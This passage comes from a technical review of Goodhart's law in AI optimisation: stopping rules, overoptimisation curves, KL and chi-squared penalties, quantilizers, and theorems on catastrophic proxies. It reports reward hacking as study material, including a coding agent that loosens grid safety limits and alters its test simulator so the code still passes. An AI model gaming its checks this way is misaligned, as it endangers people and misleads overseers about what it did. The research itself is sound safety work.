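| Centre | 4 | 4 |
| One outcome eliminated | 6.38 (D gone) | 6.5 (B gone) |
| Two outcomes eliminated | 6.8 (A and B left) | 8 (A and D left) |
| Corner | 4 (only B left) | 10 (only A left) |

Inside the tetrahedron, the AI moves straight in the proxy's direction. This raises true utility as long as the angle between the proxy and the true utility function is below 90°. When the probability of D reaches zero, it can't fall further, so the path bends and continues along a face. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the new direction may lower true utility. On the last stretch under P, the only way to raise the score is to swap A for B.

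If a developer knows that the angle is at most θ, this geometry gives a stopping rule. Stop before the first step for which

(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (the rate of increase inside the polytope).

From that point on, the path makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy's direction, so at least one function within θ of the proxy would start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy's rate of increase keeps falling, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case over the functions within θ of the proxy.

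Under P, the rate drops to 71% of its initial value on the first face and to 8% on the final edge. The angle between P and H is 39°, whose sine is 0.63, so the rule stops the AI at the start of the final edge, where true utility is 6.8, and prevents a loss of 2.8. Under Q, the rates are 79% and 57%, and the angle is 44°, whose sine is 0.70. The rule therefore stops the AI at a true utility of 8 and gives up the last 2 units without preventing any loss. A developer who knows only the angle can't tell these two cases apart.

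Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using pairs of random reward functions at varying distances from each other. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. They recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

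### Objections to the angle

The angle gives every state and action equal weight. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader called this a weird choice and argued that two functions are close only if they give similar expected utilities under the true distribution of future histories. A member of the team replied that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics. Realistic behaviour visits only a few states, but a small angle means the functions agree about most states and actions, so equal weighting captures something about generalisation.

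The weights that reversed the order of P and Q by correlation also reverse it by angle. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody can predict which states optimisation will lead to, but two functions can give similar values to most states and still differ on the few that a strong optimiser selects.

A commenter on the forum post of the same name that introduced *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, and that assuming a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true function excludes the problem. If a proxy were within ε of the true function everywhere, maximising it would give a result at most 2ε short of the true maximum. In the commenter's view, the well-known failures happen where the proxy isn't even approximately right. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes.

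The theorem still holds despite this objection, because θ has to cover the whole range of behaviour, including snake farms. But θ is hard to find. An estimate from ordinary behaviour may be far too small, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. Another commenter warned that training a language model is probably nothing like steepest ascent through visit counts, so the experiments may not apply to language models.

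### Rare, large errors

An AI that chooses among billions of options will find the ones where the proxy is most wrong, so the rarest errors can matter most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. They then keep only the options with the highest proxy scores. What happens to the goal depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger:

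- If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, the goal keeps rising. The correlation among the remaining options falls to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, the goal rises and then falls back to what random choice would have achieved.

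An option with a poor goal value needs a larger error to pass a high threshold. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the ones that are large enough exceed the required size by the same average amount, whatever that size is. If they follow a power law, the average excess grows with the required size. Among the options that pass, the worst then tend to have the highest scores, and the correlation between score and goal value turns negative. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the opposite happens, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the very best options.

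El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from the power-law case. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, the limit can be far too strict. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million, while the formula gives one in 256.

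El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that changes its user's tastes. The developers' test underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the test score had a 0.8 correlation with the true score. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score had a true score of only 986. The test's error depended on what the system did to the user, so it was not independent of the goal. They prove that without this independence the goal can become infinitely bad.

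### KL divergence and heavy tails

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation by penalising departures from a *reference policy*, the behaviour from which training starts. They measure the departure by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. An AI that always picks one of four equally likely outcomes has a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39, from its starting point. Unlike k, this number doesn't change if someone doubles the proxy's scores. The two are related, because the policy that maximises the proxy score minus β × KL is exactly the exponential weighting in the first table, with k = 1/β. Relaxing the penalty on P therefore raises true utility until the divergence reaches about 0.57 and lowers it from then on.

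A KL penalty may fail to limit the damage from rare errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

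For example, suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, so the chance of a reward above a million is one in 10¹⁸. If a new policy raises this chance to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 150, while the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If those rewards above a million are pure error, the AI's users gain nothing from the increase.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this, as P shows. None of its errors is larger than 6, so they can't have a heavy tail, but true utility still falls because there are only four outcomes and the largest error happens to be on one that is already fairly good.

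Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search found high-scoring token sequences, but they were extremely unlikely under the reference policy. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy, and its average score would be only 0.026 higher. These results suggest light-tailed errors. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true utility, and they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

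### Overoptimisation curves

The standard picture of this effect in language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained proxy reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the proxies. As KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

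gold score = d × (α − β log d), with d = √KL,

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

In the early part of the curve, under exponential weighting, true utility rises by about ρ × σ × √(2 × KL), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true utility and σ is the standard deviation of true utility, both under the reference policy. At equal KL divergence, P leads Q only up to a divergence of about 0.01.

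How far should developers optimise, given the data they have? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

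where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data help only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by less than 40%.

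Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while M and √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the evidence for the exact form is weaker than the evidence for slow growth in general. The gold scores also came from a reward model, and the test has not yet been done with people.

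*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns from a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Q follows the first pattern and P the second.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a legal experiment in which accuracy appears to decline as soon as optimisation begins. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. The proxy score climbed throughout training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, no better than chance, to 7%. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was already falling within the first tenth of training.

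Most of the collapse came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but responses were limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text), and by the end of training they reached that limit. Sahoo and Shenk therefore can't tell whether the model had learned not to commit itself or ran out of space. Either way, the proxy rewarded length that displaced the answer, but the size of the drop may reflect the limit more than any loss of legal ability. The result also comes from a single training run.

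The effect of a reward error also depends on the learning algorithm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that under policy gradient, a common method that improves a policy in small steps, some reward errors that change the order of policies are harmless or even helpful. Other errors preserve the order but slow learning. A distance based only on how two functions rank policies can't detect either effect.

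### Correlation under a reference policy

Closeness can be defined relative to the policy from which optimisation starts, called the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy *r-correlated* if its rewards have a correlation of r > 0 with the true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two reward functions may differ by any amount elsewhere. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

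In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the self-driving cars maximise average speed, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while the cars on the ramps stay stuck.

What counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. Fully optimising P gives a true utility of 4, the same as picking at random, so if random choice is the reference policy, P isn't hackable under this definition, even though true utility has fallen by more than 2 from its peak. If people already choose A 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time, the reference policy has a true utility of 5.2, so maximising P is reward hacking.

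Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true return:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are relative to the reference policy, and the σ's are standard deviations under it. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's visits, where π and π₀ are now the shares of visits that the new and reference policies make to each state-action pair. The limit applies only if the reference policy sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

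Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this by working out the worst true reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

σ_true × [r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)].

Starting from equal chances of A to D, the two limits compare with the actual gains as follows:

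| | Actual gain | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, k = 0.4 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 2.16 |
| P, full optimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Q, k = 0.4 | 4.83 | 1.86 | 2.43 |
| Q, full optimisation | 6.00 | 2.05 | 2.57 |

For P, the newer limit is almost exact and peaks near k = 0.4, where true utility also peaks. A developer who knew only the correlation could have used the limit to stop at the right time. For Q, the limit keeps rising until optimisation is nearly complete, so the same developer would have lost little by stopping then. The limit is more useful here than the angle rule, which stops optimisation for both P and Q.

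Both limits suggest penalising χ² rather than KL. In the example with the million-point rewards, the KL divergence is about 0.003, but χ² is about ten billion, because χ² grows with the ratio of the probabilities, not its logarithm. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring the change in visits rather than actions. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time barely changes its actions, but the patient's glucose may end up far outside the healthy range.

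They tested such penalties in five settings, using the best strength for each. Higher true rewards are better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
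| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, all five proxies led to reward hacking. Policies trained with the penalty on visits always beat the reference policy, while the penalty on actions barely changed the pandemic results and brought no worthwhile improvement for glucose. For the language model, the two penalties are the same because each response counts as a single choice. A developer can identify the best strength only with access to the true reward, although the penalty on visits worked well over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions.

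Liu and colleagues trained policies against their worst-case function, also in five settings, and got better worst-case returns than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Their analysis makes explicit the main weakness of this approach, which is that the correlation doesn't restrict the true reward in places the reference policy never visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

### Quantilizers

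*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the point of breakdown in advance. The stopping points above do depend on knowing something about the error, such as its largest angle or its correlation with the proxy, so a limit that needs less information would be valuable.

One candidate is the *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it, a quantilizer ranks options by expected utility and draws one at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as ordinary human behaviour. With equal chances of A to D as the base, the results are:

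| Share sampled | True utility under P | True utility under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Top 75% | 5.33 | 4 |
| Top 50% | 7 | 5 |
| Top 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Top 25% | 4 | 10 |

P is the better proxy for a quantilizer that samples from more than the top 40% of the base distribution, and Q is better for a more selective one. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has a KL divergence of log(1/q), or 0.69 for the top half. Exponential weighting with the same divergence gives about 6.1 for P and 8.2 for Q, which makes Q the better proxy. The ranking therefore depends on how the AI optimises as well as on the KL divergence.

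A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Its main safeguard is that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, whatever the proxy. If people following the base distribution cause a serious accident once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% causes one at most once in 100, even if the proxy scores accidents highly. Heavy tails don't weaken this limit, because an enormous score can put an option in the top fraction but can't raise its probability any further.

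The right value of q depends on how common the proxy's errors are. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues study an agent that sees a reward between 0 and 1 in every state, but some of those rewards are wrong. Their version of quantilisation picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ. If a fraction c of the states are corrupt, their regret bound is lowest at δ = 1 − √c. With 1% corrupt states, this threshold is 0.9. As c approaches zero, so does the average regret.

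A quantilizer can't do much better than the best behaviour that is reasonably common in its base distribution, and it inherits any harm that is common there. The safeguard also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An AI that samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the limit has to apply to whole plans rather than single steps.

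## When a nearly correct utility function leads to disaster

The more harm a slightly wrong utility function can do, the more performance a developer should give up to limit optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail, and so that even small errors can be disastrous.

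His examples each remove one value and keep the rest. An AI that understood everything about human happiness except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life. One that didn't value consciousness might fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy.

*An even deeper atheism*, an essay by Carlsmith, reconstructs the general argument behind such examples. Two utility functions can be correlated over the options that people normally consider, but a strong optimiser searches a far larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong function is no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight,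 because someone still has to show when and why the correlation breaks down. The essay also reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of small difference. Each example deletes a whole value, whereas a function learned from data might get every value a little wrong.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a utility function that leaves out something people value. It describes the state of the world by a list of numbers, called attributes, and assumes that people want more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Raising any attribute takes more resources, and a state is feasible only if the total resources it requires are within a limit. The AI's proxy utility function depends on only some of the attributes.

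In the paper's example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly from the other two attributes to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach 0.

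Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best feasible state has a true utility of 6.64. Neth sets the lowest possible beauty at 0, and the table adds two limits below 0.

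| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Reducing beauty from 0 to −10 buys only 0.07 more happiness, but the AI makes the trade because beauty costs it nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which every proxy that omits an attribute is dangerous in this way. For every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Because the set is bounded, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers true utility to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

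The condition tends to hold when increasing any attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost. It fails if the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, because an AI that maximises only y can keep giving up x to gain y forever, and each swap makes people better off. A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the theorem, roughly, as showing that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

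Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition because it ignores how low the attributes can go. If beauty can't fall below 0 and the world starts with 2 of each attribute, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. An S-shaped curve can squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 while keeping all states in the same order. The AI still ends up in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

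Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now.

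Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because its utility is then 6 and no state without beauty exceeds 4.25. It fails if the world starts with 2 of each. The condition needs only a ranking of states, so it doesn't require choosing a unit or a zero point. However, it comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain, because the conclusion follows in one step given that the omitted attributes end at their minimum. The hard question is whether the condition is true of the actual world. Neth's results also cover only where optimisation ends, not how soon true utility starts to fall.

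Omitting an attribute can be safe for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true utility gained per unit of resources used to increase it slightly. In a world with 3 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, beauty is four times as sensitive, so even a proxy that counts only beauty would raise true utility at first. They prove that optimizing a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to raise true utility near the current state, as long as the AI wastes no resources and people update the proxy before the world has changed too much. A proxy can therefore be close to H in one state of the world and far from it in another.

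If the AI can also hold all the other attributes constant, repeatedly trading the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one leads to the best feasible state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a simpler approach, which is to stop when things get worse. This requires noticing the decline, which may show up late or have other causes.

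### How few errors are enough

Cross and colleagues study what a test before deployment can rule out. In their model, developers check whether an AI's value function g is similar enough to the human value function f. If g passes, they deploy the AI, and its optimising power then grows without limit. An *optimiser* is any process that never lowers the average of g as its power grows and eventually puts all the probability on outcomes where g is near its maximum. One example is the exponential weighting used to compare P and Q. Another is a process that jumps straight to the outcome with the highest g.

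They call g *η-catastrophic* for f if the average of f ends up at or below η for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all outcomes some chance. If η is the lowest value of f, they call g simply *catastrophic*. P is 4-catastrophic for H because it leads to B. Random choice among A to D also averages 4, so the label means little unless we know how bad η is. Q leads to A, so it is not η-catastrophic for any η below 10. The same is true of the function (10, 10, 2, 0), which ties A and B, because some optimisers will choose A and the definition requires every optimiser to do badly.

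Their first result is about worlds with finitely many states. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains are approaching:

| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's function is right about three states out of four, yet a strong optimiser using it will cause the crash. Suppose the test guarantees only that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that, on a scale where 1 is the best imaginable outcome and no state reaches it, a catastrophic function can pass if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The test therefore has to exclude every error. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so a test that demands 99.9999% accuracy still allows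 one mistake.

If humans give m states the full score of 1, and f takes at least three different values, the threshold rises to (m + 1) divided by the number of states, because a catastrophic function then has to lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the worst one. If going straight were worth 1 in the railway example, a catastrophic function would need two errors. A single error could still do great harm, because it could tie the crash with the best state. Exponential weighting starting from equal chances would then lead to a crash half the time.

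The threshold also depends on the scale. If we normalise the human values by range, the value of going straight rises from 0.9 to 1 and the threshold doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, although no preference has changed. Cross and colleagues therefore assume a calibrated scale, so that they can compare the two functions directly.

### A spike at the worst state

In a continuous world, no such threshold exists. Cross and colleagues represent the world as a cube with any number of dimensions, and value functions as continuous functions that take every value from 0 to 1. The test samples states at random and guarantees that f and g differ by more than α with a probability below β. They prove that some catastrophic function passes, however small α and β are. The construction has four steps:

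1. Find a worst state, where f is 0.
2. Copy f, but trim the highest and lowest scores slightly, by no more than α/2. This leaves some room at the top of the scale.
3. Add a spike that reaches 1 exactly at the worst state. Add a dip to 0 somewhere else too, because g has to use the whole scale.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that samples fall into them with a probability below β.

The new function passes the test, but its only maximum is at the worst state. As optimisation gets stronger, all the probability moves to that state. Testing the worst state directly would prevent this, but a spike in the function right next to it could still bring human value arbitrarily close to 0.

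Limiting how steeply value functions can rise does not solve the problem in high dimensions. In one dimension, with uniform sampling and β = 0.001, a spike and a dip of equal width can each extend less than 0.00025 to either side, so the spike may need a slope of about 4,000. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.42 fills only about 0.0004 of a cube with sides of length 1. A spike that wide needs a slope of at most about 2.4 and can still pass the same test. Any realistic description of the world has far more than ten dimensions, so an error can extend over a considerable distance and still be almost impossible to find by random sampling.

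### Counting everything but trading it off wrongly

Yudkowsky's examples and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model don't show whether a proxy is safe once it includes everything people value. Cross and colleagues therefore study *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute people care about but may weight the attributes differently than people do. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and whose utility function rises with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

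Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the range of feasible attributes is bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For any state on the frontier, one can construct a proxy that ranks it highest.

In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and each has a minimum of 0. The example shows how wrong a utility function's weights have to be to lead to disaster.

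| Proxy's weight on happiness, relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3% of the true utility, and only a weight wrong by a factor of 19 eliminates beauty. Small errors can matter more when the frontier is straight. Suppose x is happiness, y is beauty, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and people value √x + √y. The proxy 1.01x + y then puts everything into happiness and reduces true utility from 3.16 to 2.24. The proxy's main error is that it ignores diminishing returns.

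Tradeoff proxies are rarely catastrophic in the full sense. They can be only if the frontier contains a state for which there is no other state that it beats in every respect, and Cross and colleagues consider such worlds unnatural. Including every attribute therefore gives some protection, but it doesn't guarantee a good compromise.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic functions exist, and have not shown how likely training is to produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural functions that pass a strict test will be well aligned. Calculating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. An obvious choice would be a distribution that favors simple functions, but like the orthogonal value, it would depend on the programming language.

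### Measuring closeness in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues replace the question of whether a bad proxy exists with the question of how much a designer must communicate to get a safe one. They measure closeness by *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = average of log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

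where p(x, y) is the probability of x and y occurring together. If X and Y are independent, the result is 0.

For example, suppose an AI knows that Mara's utilities for outcomes A to D are 10, 4, 2 and 0, but not in which order. If all 24 orders are equally likely, a proxy that reveals her whole utility function provides log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits, while one that reveals only her favourite outcome provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Those 2 bits are enough when every outcome is available, but if her favourite is unavailable, the AI has to guess among the rest. It needs all 4.58 bits to choose well whichever outcomes are available.

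Mutual information isn't a distance. A proxy that always equals −H reveals H completely, so it has as much mutual information with H as a perfect copy does, even though maximising it leads to the worst outcome. Mutual information also describes a way of producing proxies rather than one proxy and one true function. Marklund and colleagues use it only as a minimum, because a message of k bits can't give a proxy more than k bits of information about the true reward function.

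Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could fix either problem after noticing it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

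### The lower bound

The bound depends on three quantities:

- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a capable agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome.
- The safety threshold t is the average true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic.
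- The uninformed level u is what a capable agent achieves for people, on average, by maximising the best reward function chosen without any information about the true one, plus half the standard deviation of that result.

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and t is at least u. If the agent reaches the threshold, Marklund and colleagues prove that

I(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u))].

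Suppose the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the uninformed level is 0.01. The first term in the square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 = 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = −0.49. Their sum is 2.33 bits, and dividing by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

As a simplified case, suppose all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only the outcomes in one group. The designer doesn't know which group when writing the proxy, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group has to be safe about half the time, although only 1% of outcomes are safe. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and because the groups are independent, the bits add up across all million groups. Marklund and colleagues compare such a proxy to a contingency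 plan that lists a safe alternative for every situation in which the earlier choices are impossible.

A total of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. But one answer to a comparison question provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million answers, or a richer source of information, such as text people have written. The total depends mostly on attainability. Reducing the uninformed level a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the total only to 5.6 million bits, whereas reducing attainability a thousandfold raises it to 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as illustrations rather than measurements, that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

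### When values generalise

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. But real preferences are related, and someone who dislikes a power cut on Monday will almost certainly dislike one on Tuesday. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about which outcomes are good by finding out which are possible, though people have spent a long time making good outcomes easier to reach.

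Marklund and colleagues address the first problem with a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The agent knows the cells, so it can learn the value of a whole cell from one example. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of a cell, the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in it. That chance could be much higher than the chance of reaching a particular outcome.

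The argument that it isn't assumes an environment without randomness, where the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then exactly as hard to reach as each outcome in it. The assumption about attainability determines the result. The table keeps the numbers from the earlier case and varies how the outcomes in a cell are related.

| Outcomes in each cell | Attainability of a cell | Minimum information |
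|---|---|---|
| Any number, all attainable together or not at all | One in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000, each attainable independently | About one in a thousand | About 2,300 bits |
| 1 million, each attainable independently | 0.63 | 3.7 bits |

Neither extreme is realistic, but the first seems a poor fit for the coding agent. An outcome there is a complete record of prompts, data and logs, and any particular record is hard to attain partly because it includes details such as the exact time of every log entry. People are indifferent between records that differ only in such details, and the agent has to reach just one of them. The first row fits better when a whole group of outcomes is out of reach for one reason, such as a grid without the capacity to keep every home supplied. To estimate the true requirement, we would have to measure how much of an outcome's unattainability comes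 from details that nobody cares about.

### Goldilocks' Law

If a designer can't provide enough information for full optimisation, weaker optimisation may still help. Marklund and colleagues start with the policies that do best, on average, for an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. They then shift probability towards policies with higher proxy scores, using the same exponential weighting as before. They prove that, with finitely many policies and outcomes, every information budget, however small, allows a proxy that does better than the starting policies at some positive level of optimisation pressure. The only other condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law* because the pressure must be neither too weak nor too strong.

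The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. It can contain as little information about the true reward as one likes, but it still tends to be slightly higher when the true reward is higher. If outcomes A to D start out equally likely, H has a variance of 14. With a proxy equal to 0.1 × H plus noise, average true utility initially rises at a rate of 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 as k increases from 0.

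Like the spike, this is an existence result. It doesn't apply to every proxy, since optimizing −H makes things worse from the first step, and it doesn't identify the right level of pressure. With very little information, the gain may also be too small to matter.

### Would an optimiser find the error?

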